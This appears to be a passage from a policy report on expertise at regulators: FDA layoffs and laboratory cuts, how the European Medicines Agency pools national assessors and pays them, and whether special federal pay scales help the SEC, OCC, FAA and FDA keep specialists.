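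The April 1 layoffs did more damage. Virtually all the scientists at the field laboratories in Detroit and San Juan lost their jobs, leaving only New York and Irvine, California, to do this drug work, according to CBS News' *FDA to undo some layoffs, after cuts to inspections and drug safety*. The two laboratories had checked whether medicines stockpiled for the military and for pandemics were still usable. Some of their chemists had also travelled abroad with inspectors to help with difficult factories. Work on fraudulent medicines stalled, partly because of problems transferring custody of samples.

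A source told RAPS that the FDA's San Francisco laboratory had been "decimated", and complained that the agency was keeping inspectors but not the people who test their samples (*Thousands of FDA staff fired in latest RIF*, 2025). At least two dozen food scientists in San Francisco and Chicago had lost their jobs, according to Medical Design & Development's *FDA to Rehire Fired Staffers Who Booked Inspection Trips*, although Makary repeatedly said that the agency had fired no scientists. Later that month, supervisors told scientists in Detroit, Puerto Rico, Chicago and San Francisco to expect their jobs back. The health department blamed bad personnel data.

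Small staff losses could stop a whole programme. The FDA checks a national network of food laboratories by having them test samples whose contents it already knows. It suspended these checks until at least the end of September after cuts that included a quality officer, a chemist and two microbiologists, according to Reuters' *US FDA Suspends Food Safety Quality Checks* (2025). The planned tests included ones for a parasite in spinach and a weedkiller in barley.

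NCTR lost about 75 of its 285 government employees to layoffs and resignations, mostly in finance, personnel, communications and purchasing, according to Arkansas Business' *Federal Layoffs Hit Arkansas FDA Lab, Leaving Research In Limbo*. Makary defended the agency-wide cuts by pointing to the FDA's 2,600 staff in personnel, contracts and budgeting, RAPS reported. He may have been right that the FDA had too many, but the head of the alliance that works with NCTR warned that once researchers ran out of the supplies they need for experiments, nobody would be able to order more.

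For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed much deeper cuts. It requested $56.3 million and 209 posts for NCTR. It proposed 183 posts for the field laboratories, fewer than half the number in 2025, with those for human drugs falling from 136 to 53. Congress instead gave NCTR $71.8 million. The agency also kept buildings it had planned to give up in 2026 and asked for $46.4 million to continue paying for them, according to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2027*.

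That second request would move NCTR out of the FDA. The administration wants to merge it with four other federal programmes into a new centre for chemicals and toxins at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), because it considers the present work on such hazards "fragmented and reactive" (HHS's *FY 2027 Budget in Brief*). NCTR's budget would fall to $56.3 million, according to CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table*. A merger could reduce duplicated work among toxicologists. It would also put NCTR's scientists in a different agency from the reviewers who use their results, and the scientists' work would have to compete for attention with the CDC's own priorities.

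The House Appropriations Committee rejected the move. Its bill, which the House passed on June 4, would keep NCTR in the FDA with $69.5 million (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The committee also wants the FDA to rely less on animal tests and more on cell cultures and computer models. Someone has to check whether those methods are accurate, as FDA scientists did for CiPA over nearly a decade, and NCTR is one of the few places in the agency equipped to compare them with results in animals.

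## How does the European Medicines Agency pool experts from national authorities?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) mostly borrows its experts from other public bodies, whereas the FDA reviews companies' evidence on new medicines mainly with its own staff. About 92 of the EMA's own staff worked on applications for new human medicines in 2025, according to its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). The assessors who judge those applications work for national authorities across the EU and in Iceland and Norway. In all, the EMA can call on more than 5,000 experts.

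These experts keep their jobs at home, like the secondees whom British financial regulators borrow, but they usually come from a public authority with no product to sell. Pooling matters most for difficult medicines. Companies must apply through the EMA to sell a gene or cell therapy, or a new drug for cancer, diabetes, a viral infection or a rare disease. Malta, with about half a million people, could hardly employ a specialist in each of these fields, and even Germany would struggle to cover them all in depth.

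### One application, from offer to decision

Between 18 and seven months before it applies, a company asks the EMA to confirm that its medicine is eligible, according to EUPATI's *Pre-submission*, a course for patient representatives. National authorities then offer to lead the assessment. The EMA's committee for human medicines, which has a member from each country, appoints a rapporteur to lead it and a co-rapporteur from another authority. The choice is supposed to be based on expertise, and the company does not make it. A separate safety committee names its own rapporteur, who examines the plan for managing the medicine's risks.

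The law then gives the EMA 210 days of working time.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 80 | The rapporteur's team sends its first assessment to the committee. In the traditional system, the co-rapporteur's team sends a separate one. |
| 103 | Other committee members have commented. |
| 110 | The teams discuss the assessments with peer reviewers by teleconference. |
| 120 | The committee sends the company a list of questions, and the clock stops until it answers. |
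| 121 to 180 | The two teams assess the answers together. If problems remain, the committee asks again and can stop the clock a second time. |
| 210 | The committee adopts its opinion, by vote if members disagree. |
| Up to 67 days later | The European Commission grants or refuses the authorisation. |

The clock stopped for an average of 159 days in 2025 while companies answered questions, so an application that used all 210 days allowed for assessment and had an average stop would take about a year to reach an opinion. Companies normally get three months to answer the first list of questions, but they can ask for longer. Citeline's *Centralised Procedure* reported the three-month limit when the agency introduced it. Since September 2024 the committee has discussed every request for more time. The average stop fell by 46 days between its peak in 2022 and 2025, and the EMA credits these discussions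 for much of the fall.

The EMA is also urging assessors to drop questions that are "nice-to-haves". A pooled system probably produces more of these than a single agency would, because two national teams, a safety rapporteur and almost 30 other committee members can each add a question, and nobody gains much by removing a colleague's question.

The committee recommended 104 new medicines in 2025 and issued negative opinions on seven. Each country's member has one vote, however little its authority contributed to the assessments, so most members have to rely on reports by other countries' teams. This voting system also makes the committee hard for a company to win over, because a company that has worked closely with one national authority still has to persuade members from other countries. The committee recommended refusing aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had approved against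 the advice of its own outside experts, although one case can't show which agency has the better design.

### What is a second reading worth?

Suppose each team has a 30 percent chance of missing a flaw in a trial. If the teams work independently, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent. But a co-rapporteur who starts from the rapporteur's report may miss the same flaw for the same reason. If the second team has a 60 percent chance of missing a flaw that the first team missed, the chance that both miss it doubles to 18 percent. The second reading is still useful, but much of its value depends on the teams working independently.

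Assessing applications also takes a lot of staff time. In a sample of applications to change a medicine's approved uses, rapporteurs' teams spent an average of 277 hours and co-rapporteurs' teams 135. The sample covers only ten applications for the rapporteurs and three for the co-rapporteurs, and the EMA warns that it is not fully representative.

The EMA has cut back on second assessments when experts were scarce. In 2021, with assessors busy on Covid-19 products, it had co-rapporteurs critique the rapporteur's report on a new medicine instead of writing a full assessment. From May that year it mostly left them out of decisions on new uses for other medicines, according to an EMA presentation. In 2025 it began testing the use of a single rapporteur for simpler biosimilars, which are near-copies of existing biological medicines (EMA's *Chapter 1*). Biosimilars are a sensible place to cut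 back, since assessors already know a great deal about the original product.

To help decide where else it can save, the EMA could count the questions on the day-120 list that came only from the co-rapporteur. Counting how many of those questions changed the medicine's label or the committee's opinion would be even more useful. The EMA could do both using the two teams' reports on past applications, which it has on file. It could also compare full second assessments with critiques, but it would have to allow for the kinds of medicine that received each.

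Two teams also can't catch problems that are visible only in data neither has seen. European assessors have traditionally worked mainly from the company's own analyses, while FDA statisticians work from individual patients' data, so two careful European teams could both accept a result like that of the Anturane trial. The EMA has been running a pilot in which assessors receive the raw trial data, which may improve their work more than adding a third team would.

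### Teams from several countries

A small authority may have an excellent toxicologist but nobody who can judge how a company makes an antibody, so it could not assess a whole application alone. Multinational assessment teams let it contribute the part of the assessment it does well.

The idea came from a November 2012 meeting of the Baltic Sea Consortium, according to the EMA's *Multinational assessment team concept* (2023). The consortium brought together Poland, the three Baltic states and five Nordic countries. The EMA first allowed such teams only for co-rapporteurs, then extended them to rapporteurs and to scientific advice in 2015. Since 2023, national authorities have also been able to form a team to assess a new use for any medicine the EMA oversees.

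The EMA's *Multinational assessment teams* (2025) describes how a team forms. The authority that wants to lead works out which skills the application needs and looks for partners, using a list of each country's expertise if necessary. If the committee accepts its offer, the partners agree on who will do what and how to divide the payment. The EMA then pays each partner directly but takes no part in their agreement and will not settle disputes about money.

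For later changes to an approved medicine, the lead authority always gets 10 percent of the payment. The other 90 percent goes to the authorities that assess the parts of the file affected by the change, in proportions fixed in advance for that medicine. Suppose the partners have weighted manufacturing quality, animal studies and clinical data at 25, 25 and 50, and the company submits only new animal and clinical data. From a €100,000 payment, the lead gets €10,000, the authority that assesses the animal studies gets €30,000 and the one that assesses the clinical data gets €60,000. The authority responsible for quality gets nothing because there are no new quality data to assess.

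The lead authority remains responsible for the quality of the whole report, including any part it gave to a partner because it lacked the specialists. It therefore has its own expertise gap, although the partner has no commercial reason to mislead it.

Nearly every member state had joined one of these teams by the time of the Brexit vote or soon after, but the teams had handled only about 10 percent of the applications submitted in 2015, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Multinational Approach Brings All But Two Member States Into New Drug*.

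### Who does the work, and who gets paid

Under the fee rules that applied until January 2025, national authorities generally shared half of the fee for a new application. The EMA now pays them a set amount for each type of task, based on the task's estimated cost, and the amount is the same for every country. An assessor's time costs much more in Copenhagen than in Sofia, so the flat rate should favour authorities in countries with lower wages.

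National authorities received €234.7 million in 2025, about 43 percent of what the EMA charged in fees. These payments are also a good guide to how the work is divided. The middle columns below cover all of the authorities' work for the EMA, including inspections and veterinary medicines, while the last column covers only applications for new human medicines.

| Country | Total paid (€ million) | Share of total | Paid for new human medicines (€ million) |
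|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30.9 | 13.1% | 6.4 |
| Netherlands | 26.4 | 11.2% | 4.5 |
| Sweden | 22.3 | 9.5% | 4.4 |
| France | 18.0 | 7.7% | 4.0 |
| Denmark | 14.5 | 6.2% | 2.1 |
| Austria | 14.3 | 6.1% | 3.5 |
| Spain | 13.4 | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Ireland | 13.3 | 5.6% | 1.2 |
| 21 other countries | 81.6 | 34.8% | 17.4 |

Eight countries earned almost two thirds of the money. Five of them (Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, France and Austria) earned just over half of what the EMA paid for assessing new human medicines. Greece, Romania, Bulgaria, Luxembourg and Cyprus together earned less than 1 percent of the total.

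Population explains little of this. Sweden and Greece each have a little over ten million people, but Sweden's authority earned about 30 times as much as Greece's. Austria earned far more than Italy, which has more than six times as many people. Authorities that have assessed many cancer drugs have the staff and the record to win the next one, so less experienced authorities get little practice. The flat rate has not obviously changed this pattern, though one year is too short to judge it. Croatia is an encouraging exception, since it earned slightly more than Denmark from new human medicines.

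Some concentration is desirable because specialists improve by seeing many similar cases, but it becomes a weakness when one of the busiest authorities runs short of staff. The EMA can pay an authority for its work and train its assessors (it advertised 121 training events in 2025), but it cannot make a national government approve new posts or raise salaries. A hiring freeze by the German or Dutch government would slow decisions for patients in every other member country.

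Companies can also disrupt the work by applying later than planned, as many do. National authorities reserve staff for the planned date, and a specialist who has kept three months free for one application cannot easily use that time for another. In the first eight months of 2024, 8.2 percent of rapporteur appointments for new applications were reassigned, up from 4.2 percent in 2023, according to the EMA's *Update on Rapporteur appointments*. That is about 14 changes compared with eight, so chance could account for much of the increase.

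Authorities have good financial reasons to compete for this work. A rapporteur leads the evaluation of new information about a medicine after approval (EMA's *Chapter 2*), and the authorities receive a share of the annual fee the company pays to keep the medicine on the market. In 2025 these annual payments came to €84.6 million, or roughly €49,000 for each authorised medicine, human or veterinary. The total was nearly twice what the authorities earned from new human medicines.

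This gives the rapporteur's authority a small financial stake in approval, because a refused medicine brings in no annual fees. The co-rapporteur's authority has the same stake, so a second assessment does not remove the incentive. The effect is probably weak, because the assessors do not receive the money themselves and have to convince a committee whose other members gain nothing from the approval. Paying each authority a fixed yearly amount for safety work, regardless of which medicines it had assessed, would remove the incentive but also weaken the reward for taking on difficult applications.

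Authorities earned €31.5 million in 2025 for scientific advice, in which they help the EMA advise companies on how to design trials and other studies. Giving this advice creates a different problem, because an authority that has recommended a trial design may find it hard to criticise that design two years later. The EMA can avoid this by appointing a rapporteur from another country, which is easier with 29 countries to choose from than inside a single agency. That may still be difficult in a narrow field, where the person best qualified to assess a medicine may be the one who gave the advice.

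Companies paid nothing in 2025 for the EMA to review their plans for studies in children, but the national authorities still received €4.7 million for that work. This feature of the fee system deserves copying, because without the payment an authority short of staff would have a reason to leave these plans until last.

### Declaring and restricting interests

Every expert must declare financial and other interests each year and submit a CV. The EMA publishes both, and an expert cannot take part in any work until the agency has assessed the declaration. A computer first assigns the declaration an interest level, and EMA staff then decide what the expert may do in each procedure, based on the kind of interest, how recent it is and the task.

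The EMA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules for experts in May 2025 after losing in court. In one of the cases, the EU's Court of Justice had annulled the refusal to authorise a medicine for alcohol dependence because an expert the EMA had consulted was also leading research on a rival product. Now an expert with a current interest in a product must stay out of decisions on that product and on others for the same condition. People who have worked for a drug company, advised one or run one of its trials face restrictions for three years afterwards. The same rules apply to committee members and to experts the EMA consults only once.

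These restrictions limit the role of doctors who run trials of a new treatment, and those doctors often know the most about it. For a very rare disease, there may be hardly anyone else to ask. The EMA can still call them as "expert witnesses" who answer specific questions. As with secondees who advise but do not decide, this works only if the permanent decision-makers can recognise a slanted answer.

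The EMA checked the declarations of all 934 experts who registered in 2025 and found errors in 46. In 29 cases, the expert had left out a recent job, consultancy or trial, or a link to a research organisation, that appeared on their CV. Dishonest experts could leave the same job off both documents, so the check catches careless people much better than dishonest ones. The EMA also investigated two experts who had failed to declare interests incompatible with their work, one of them a current consultancy for a drug company. It decided that neither had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. One gave up the interest, and the other stopped working for the EMA for as long as the interest lasts.

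An expert who reports an intention to join a drug company must stop all work for the EMA immediately. Two experts did so in 2025. This rule addresses the situation that the revolving-door studies found riskiest, in which an official already knows the future employer. It cannot help while an expert is still negotiating and hasn't told the EMA.

### When the British left

When the United Kingdom left the EU, the network lost one of its strongest and busiest national authorities. Estimates at the time put the British authority's share of the assessment work at roughly 15 to 20 percent, which is at least as large as Germany's share of the payments today.

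The EMA announced in April 2018 that authorities in other countries would take over more than 370 medicines from British authorities. *Brexit*, an article for drug manufacturers, explains how the EMA divided them. For biosimilars and medicines with a full set of trial data, the existing co-rapporteur usually became the rapporteur, up to a limit of ten medicines per authority. The EMA gave generic medicines to newer member states that had done little of this work and wanted more. It also tried to keep together medicines with the same active ingredient or from the same company.

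The co-rapporteur system helped here because a second team already knew the file for each of the more complex medicines. If one agency had employed all the experts on a medicine and lost them, their successors would have had to start by reading thousands of pages.

Brexit's effect on the speed of reviews is harder to isolate. The law caps the EMA's working time, so Brexit was more likely to lengthen clock stops or lead the agency to neglect other tasks. The EMA did cut back elsewhere. In 2018, for example, it suspended publication of companies' clinical data, though partly because it was moving from London to Amsterdam. Clock stops peaked at an average of about 205 days in 2022, two years after the UK left. But the pandemic had strained assessors and companies in the meantime, so the peak is weak evidence that Brexit slowed reviews.

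The network also had unusually good conditions for absorbing the loss, because it had nearly four years between the referendum and the UK's departure and knew exactly which medicines it had to reassign. A pooled system protects better against the loss of one member than against a shortage that affects them all. If several governments cut their authorities' budgets in the same year, the network would have much less time to adjust.

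### The reform of 2026

The EU has rewritten its medicines law. In 2023 the European Commission proposed shortening the EMA's assessment time from 210 days to 180 and the Commission's decision time from 67 days to 46. It also proposed reducing the scientific committees for human medicines from six to two, one for assessing medicines and one for safety. Specialists in rare diseases, children's medicines, advanced therapies and herbal products would join working parties or a pool of experts instead. The European Parliament and the member governments amended the proposal before adopting the law, so the final version may differ on these details.

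Having fewer committees would reduce duplication. Currently, the committee for advanced therapies drafts an opinion on each gene therapy, then the main committee debates the same medicine and adopts the final opinion. But specialists moved from a committee to a working party might have less influence because they would no longer have a vote.

Shortening the assessment period by 30 working days, as proposed, would save less time than the 46 days by which the average clock stop fell between 2022 and 2025 under the old law. It would also leave national assessors a seventh less time for each file unless their governments hired more of them.

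Member governments adopted the package in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). Parliament gave final approval on November 25, and the EU published the texts on December 3 as Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649. They enter into force on December 23, 2026, but most provisions apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. The EMA has begun to discuss new ways of working with its committees and has two years to settle them.

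## Can special pay scales keep experts in public service?

The EMA pays national authorities for their assessors' time but cannot raise the assessors' salaries. Congress can raise salaries at American regulators, and since 1989 it has let bank supervisors, the FAA, the SEC and parts of the FDA set pay outside the ordinary government scale. The evidence suggests this helps them compete for lawyers, economists and physicians. It closes much less of the pay gap for people who could earn several times a government salary on Wall Street.

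### The ordinary scale and its ceiling

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades that dates from 1949. The grade depends on the job, and pay within a grade rises in steps. The government adds a local supplement, which ranges from 17.06 to 46.34 percent in 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026). Nobody on the schedule may earn more than $197,200, the rate for level IV of the separate scale for senior political appointees.

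This ceiling leaves senior specialists in expensive cities little room for a raise. The Commerce Department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) imply that the lowest salary in grade 15, the top grade, is $126,384 before the local supplement. In San Francisco the supplement brings it to about $185,000. An expert who reaches grade 15 there can gain only about $12,000 more under the ceiling.

### Who may pay more

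During the savings and loan crisis, when hundreds of lenders failed, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989. In it, Congress let the bank regulators pay above the General Schedule and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. The OCC now has nine pay bands of its own, with its economists in the fifth and sixth.

The FAA has had its own personnel system since 1996. It replaced many of the old grades with broad bands linked to market pay and performance. The law caps FAA pay, including local supplements, at level II of the political scale, according to *ATSPP Pay Bands* (2025), a table from the air traffic controllers' union, NATCA. Level II is $228,000 in 2026.

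The SEC got similar freedom over pay in 2002 so that it could match the bank regulators. Its cap for staff below senior officer is $289,400, according to the SEC's *Compensation Overview*.

The FDA has several pay exceptions for different groups of staff. Under Title 42, the part of federal law on public health, it can pay some senior scientists and advisers up to $400,000. Section 3072 of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets it set pay for a much wider range of scientific, technical and professional staff, up to the President's annual salary, which is also $400,000. Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires each salary to be public. Congress first limited this power to staff who work on medical products, and in 2022 extended it to those who work on food and cosmetics.

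The European Central Bank (ECB) has comparable freedom. Its statute lets its Governing Council set staff pay, so its bank supervisors are not on the EU's civil-service scale. Banks fund the supervision through an annual fee. Supervisory teams combine ECB staff with staff from national authorities, so two people who check the same model may earn quite different salaries.

### Public and private pay for similar work

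Job notices show what agencies pay under these powers. In August 2026, the SEC sought a financial engineer in New York at grade 14 of its own pay scale, according to IAQF's *Quantitative Research Analyst* (2026), a notice on a professional association's site. The SEC's published rates for that grade in New York range from about $156,000 to $265,000. The OCC figures come from its *Attorney Advisor (Enforcement), NB-905-V/VI* (2026), a notice for a lawyer in the same two pay bands as its economists. The figures for engineers and physicians come from the Department of Transportation's *Public Notice for Aerospace Engineer (Direct Hire)* and FDA's *Physician* (2026).

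| Work | Government salary range | Pay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative analyst, SEC, New York | About $156,000 to $265,000 | Upwards of $500,000 for experienced people on Wall Street in the early 2010s |
| Economist, OCC, Washington | $104,923 to $251,879 | As above, for those who build trading models |
| Aerospace engineer, FAA | $52,998 to $172,257 | Median of about $135,000 for all US aerospace engineers in 2024 |
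| Physician, FDA | $171,700 to $280,658 | Median of at least $239,200 for all US physicians in 2024 |

The medians come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover people at every stage of their careers, including some government employees, so they are only a rough guide to what Boeing or a drug company would offer an experienced specialist. The government ranges are also wide, and new recruits rarely start at the top. Reach Capital's *Attorney* (2026), a notice for a grade 14 post at the SEC in Washington, lists a range of $151,597 to $256,833, with initial pay below the maximum.

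The top salary for grade 14 in Washington is $187,093 under the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale, according to the Treasury Department's *Financial Economist* (2026). The SEC's maximum for the same grade and city is 37 percent higher.

The FAA has used its freedom to set pay much less generously, at least for engineers. Its advertised maximum of $172,257 is about $25,000 below the ceiling of the ordinary scale it left in 1996. Some FDA scientists are paid about the same. FDA's *Regulatory Scientific Reviewer (Pharmacologist)* (2026) lists a range of $121,785 to $169,583. The legal power to pay more helps an agency recruit only if it has the money and the will to use that power.

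*Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2025) gives a better idea of what a typical financial regulator gains by leaving. It compares the last government salaries of 904 people who left US financial agencies with their starting pay in the next job. In 2023 dollars, average base pay rose from about $135,000 to more than $205,000, and bonuses and other payments brought the total to nearly $300,000. The data provider estimated private pay from job titles, employers and locations, so these figures are approximate. The figures also cover only people who left, many of whom presumably had better offers than the colleagues who stayed.

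### How much of a gap a special scale closes

According to GAO, the FDA compared its Cures Act salaries with market data from 2019 and found that the midpoint of the pay band for a supervisory regulatory counsel, a lawyer who leads a team, was 10 percent below the market median. The midpoint in 2021 was $199,758, so the market median would have been about $222,000. The highest General Schedule salary in Washington was $172,500.

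Without the special scale, the lawyer's pay would have been $49,500 below the market median. The midpoint of the special band was $27,300 above the General Schedule's maximum, so it closed 55 percent of the gap.

How much of the pay gap the special scale closed depended on a lawyer's place in the pay band. At the bottom, the scale paid $163,962, compared with $144,128 at grade 15 of the General Schedule, which closed only about a quarter of the gap with the market median. At the top, it paid $235,553, more than the median, but any salary above the midpoint needed approval from an internal board.

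The same calculation gives a very different result for a "quant", a specialist who builds financial models. In the early 2010s the OCC offered quants at most $175,000, while Fox Business reported that Wall Street paid $500,000 or more. The ordinary ceiling at the time was about $155,500, so the OCC's best offer closed only about 6 percent of the $344,500 gap between that ceiling and $500,000. The OCC's current maximum of $251,879 for economists in Washington would close 18 percent if Wall Street pay had not risen since then.

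The OCC could afford to pay a small group of specialists much more. An extra $100,000 a year for each of 50 people would cost $5 million, about 0.4 percent of what the agency spent in fiscal 2025. The harder problem is probably explaining to an examiner-in-charge why a modeller two levels down earns more. The OCC advertised an examiner-in-charge post in New York at $214,522 to $315,400 (*Supervisory National Bank Examiner (Examiner-in-Charge), NB-570-VII.2*, 2026), so a modeller on $350,000 would earn more than the person in charge of supervising a global bank.

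### Departures from the SEC

The SEC's experience before 2002 shows how low pay can drive staff away. In 2000 the agency lost 13.8 percent of its permanent staff and 17.5 percent of its lawyers, according to *Pay Parity Implementation*, a plan it sent to Congress. The government-wide rates were 6.8 and 8.2 percent. The bank regulators paid up to 40 percent more for similar work. In fiscal 2002, for example, a second-year lawyer could earn up to $72,000 at the SEC and $97,800 at the FDIC.

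The SEC estimated that a new employee was at most half as productive as an experienced colleague after one year, and 80 percent as productive after two. Examiners who left in 1999 had stayed an average of 1.9 years. The agency was losing people to better-paid jobs at about the time they became useful.

It had already tried a smaller remedy, paying experienced lawyers and accountants about 10 percent extra from 1992, which reduced departures for a while. But people on the special rates could not receive the yearly local increases that began in 1994, so their advantage soon shrank. Unless a pay supplement is tied to ordinary pay, general raises will gradually erase it.

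The 2002 law offered a lasting solution but did not fund it. The SEC estimated the cost at $76 million a year, or about $25,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 employees. The White House left that money out of its budget request but let the SEC ask Congress to redirect about $25 million from fees collected earlier. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) warned that the lack of funding meant little relief in the short term, and that staff shortages had already delayed important regulatory work.

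It is hard to tell how much the new scale helped. Turnover had already fallen to 8.5 percent in 2001, before the law took effect. The SEC partly credited a new round of special rates that began that March, but the end of the technology boom had probably also reduced outside offers. Comparing turnover after the 2002 law with turnover in 2000 would wrongly attribute this earlier drop to the law.

SEC staff became happier with their pay and jobs between 2001 and 2004, according to a GAO survey described in Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004). Kalmenovitz (2020) provides stronger evidence that pay affected the agency's work. He studied SEC enforcement lawyers from 2002 to 2017, partly through pay differences that arose when the agency moved everyone to a new pay system under fixed rules. Lawyers who stood to gain more from promotion did more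 enforcement work and helped detect more severe misconduct. This shows that the prospect of higher pay can motivate existing staff, but not that higher pay attracts better recruits.

### Vacancies and hiring at the FDA

The FDA had a similar problem. In 2018 it reported that salaries in ten of its most important occupations were at least 20 percent below the private-sector average. *FDA Updates on Cures Act Workforce Enhancements* (Mezher, 2018) reports that vacancies at the agency's drug centre fell from more than 900 in May 2016 to 650 in July 2017. But the FDA did not use its Cures Act powers until early 2018, so higher pay under the act cannot explain the fall.

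By October 2021 the FDA had 1,150 employees on the Cures Act scale, up from 379 a year earlier. They included 147 physicians and 35 mathematical statisticians. An earlier FDA analysis had found that most people on the scale were already working for the agency when they moved onto it. Some of them might otherwise have left, but others would have stayed at their old salaries, so paying them more added no expertise.

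GAO found in 2022 that the FDA had no good way to tell how often each of these things happened. The FDA pointed out that retention had improved since 2018, but its officials admitted that economic uncertainty and remote work during the pandemic could also explain the improvement. GAO recommended performance measures for the FDA's hiring and pay strategies. According to GAO's follow-up, the FDA included some in a workforce plan it sent to Congress in January 2024.

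A later, more positive assessment by Eastern Research Group found that few people left the FDA up to fiscal 2024, and that it kept staff better than similar agencies and industry did. But turnover was already fairly low in 2018, at about 5 percent, before many people had moved to the new scale.

The Cures Act also lets the FDA write its own job descriptions and approach candidates directly instead of advertising posts. These powers may matter as much as the pay. Under the ordinary rules, a pharmacologist needed a set number of chemistry credits, so someone with an excellent doctorate could fail to qualify because they had taken too few chemistry courses as an undergraduate.

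Hiring remains slow despite these powers. In 2018 the FDA aimed to fill a post in less than 80 days, but Eastern Research Group heard estimates of five to 18 months for the whole process. The group could not calculate a reliable average because the data were in separate systems. The FDA loses some good candidates while they wait, and a higher salary will not help if they accept another job before the agency makes an offer.

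### The power nobody used

Section 3071 of the Cures Act enlarged the health department's service for senior biomedical researchers from 500 posts to 2,000, opened it to people who assess medical products, and raised the maximum salary to $400,000. In May 2020, more than three years after the law passed, the department had not used these new powers to recruit or keep any scientists, according to *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* (Mezher, 2020).

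The department had issued regulations for the service only the month before. It was still deciding how to divide the posts among the FDA and three other agencies, and FDA officials expected to need up to six more months to choose people once they had their share. In October 2021 the service still made up less than 1 percent of the FDA's workforce.

The delay probably mattered less to the FDA than it might have, because section 3072 let the agency pay equally high salaries. But the delay shows why a pay law should set a deadline and name an office responsible for carrying it out. The FDA already had nine hiring and pay systems, each with its own approvals and limits. Managers also had to justify in writing why each Cures Act candidate was "outstanding", which most had never had to do under the ordinary system.

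### Higher pay and merit pay

Agencies that leave the General Schedule often both raise salaries and replace nearly automatic yearly step increases with raises that depend on a manager's appraisal. These changes can have opposite effects on whether people stay.

Chen and colleagues measured how merit pay affected staff departures at nine US financial agencies. The agencies adopted it at different times between 1981 and 2006, so the researchers could compare staff at each agency with staff at others, most of which had not yet done so. The study covered about 32,000 people and the three years before and after each change. Merit pay raised voluntary departures by 43 to 57 percent, from an average rate of about 8 percent a year. Average pay did not change significantly, so the study does not show how raising everyone's pay would affect departures.

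Merit pay also made people work harder, at least by one measure. Staff who wrote regulations produced about 75 percent more new documents per person. But people who left after the change started their next jobs on much higher pay than comparable leavers from other agencies, which suggests merit pay had also made them more attractive to private employers.

Departures rose by 4.1 percentage points among people with few colleagues in the same office and occupation, and by 2.6 points among those with many. Chen and colleagues think this is because managers find it harder to judge someone who has few peers. Most of the specialists an overseer needs to close an expertise gap, such as the only person in an office who understands a certain kind of model, have few peers. Departures also rose more in agencies where many employees did not understand how managers rated them.

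The comparison covered only ten agencies, so unusual events at one or two could have affected the estimates. But the study found much the same effect among senior executives across the government, whose pay began to depend on appraisals in 2004. Their departures rose by about 40 percent, even though the same reform raised their pay ceiling.

The best evidence on the level of pay comes from a field experiment in Mexico by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013). A government programme advertised the same jobs at 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, who were no less committed to public service, and made people more likely to accept an offer. This counts against the common worry that good pay attracts the wrong people to government. But the jobs were in local development work in poor areas, so the size of the effect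 may not carry over to bank economists.

Together, the two studies support paying scarce specialists a high base salary rather than a large bonus. The FDA's *Title 21* page promotes the Cures Act scale as "Pay for Performance", with raises based on performance and "not just longevity". Tying raises to performance could backfire with the few experts whose work their managers are least able to judge.

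### Regulators bidding against each other

When one regulator raises pay, others come under pressure to match it. Much of the SEC's case for higher pay in 2002 was that bank regulators paid more. NTEU, a union representing staff at both the SEC and the FDIC, argued in its *Statement to Senate Banking Committee* that SEC employees sometimes worked beside better-paid FDIC staff, and that this hurt their morale. It put FDIC turnover at under 5 percent a year. After the SEC got its new scale, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, left the General Schedule in 2003.

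Some of the resulting recruitment only moves experts from one government agency to another. The head of the OCC's quantitative economists told Reuters that his team had recently poached a senior quant from another agency, according to Fox Business. Comparable pay scales across agencies limit this kind of bidding, but they also make it harder for one regulator to pay what a rare skill costs.

The same competition can happen inside one agency. The FDA's drug centre planned to use the Cures Act scale as widely as possible, while the smaller biologics centre held back because it feared it could not afford the salaries in the long run. Officials told GAO that these differences were creating pay disparities and competition between centres, and that they worried about morale. A consulting firm had found that staff suspected centres of poaching from one another. In 2021 about 80 percent of FDA employees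 were still in the ordinary hiring system, which meant many could see a colleague earn more for similar work.

Regulators that charge industry fees can fund higher salaries more easily. The OCC can raise its assessments on banks, and user fees support much of the FDA's drug review. The SEC also collects fees, but Congress decides how much of the money it may spend, which is why its pay law came without funding. An agency that can raise its own money can respond faster when it starts losing people, but it also relies more on the industry it oversees.

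### Other reasons to stay

Regulators are unlikely to match the highest salaries in finance, so they have to offer something banks cannot. The OCC's *Economics Careers* advertises access to regulatory data and powerful computers, along with work that shapes rules and bank examinations. The head of the OCC's team thought the mix of research, policy and contact with banks attracted "the right person". Andrew Lo, the MIT professor who advised the OCC without pay, said his students wanted to make a difference.

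Bank jobs may also be less appealing than their salaries suggest. A former Wall Street quant who ran a recruitment business told Reuters that bank quants were spending 50 to 60 percent of their time on regulatory matters, and hated it. Someone in that position may prefer to work on regulation for the regulator, where they would see many banks instead of one.

Mission seems to matter at the FDA as well. Eastern Research Group found that belief in the agency's work encouraged people to stay, while lower pay than in industry and too few chances for promotion could push them to leave. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in actual departures. After merit pay began, departures rose among financial regulators who had given up little pay to join the government, but not among those who had given up a lot. Departures also rose among people hired during recessions. An agency that recruits in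 a downturn can therefore hire good people cheaply, but should expect to lose more of them later.

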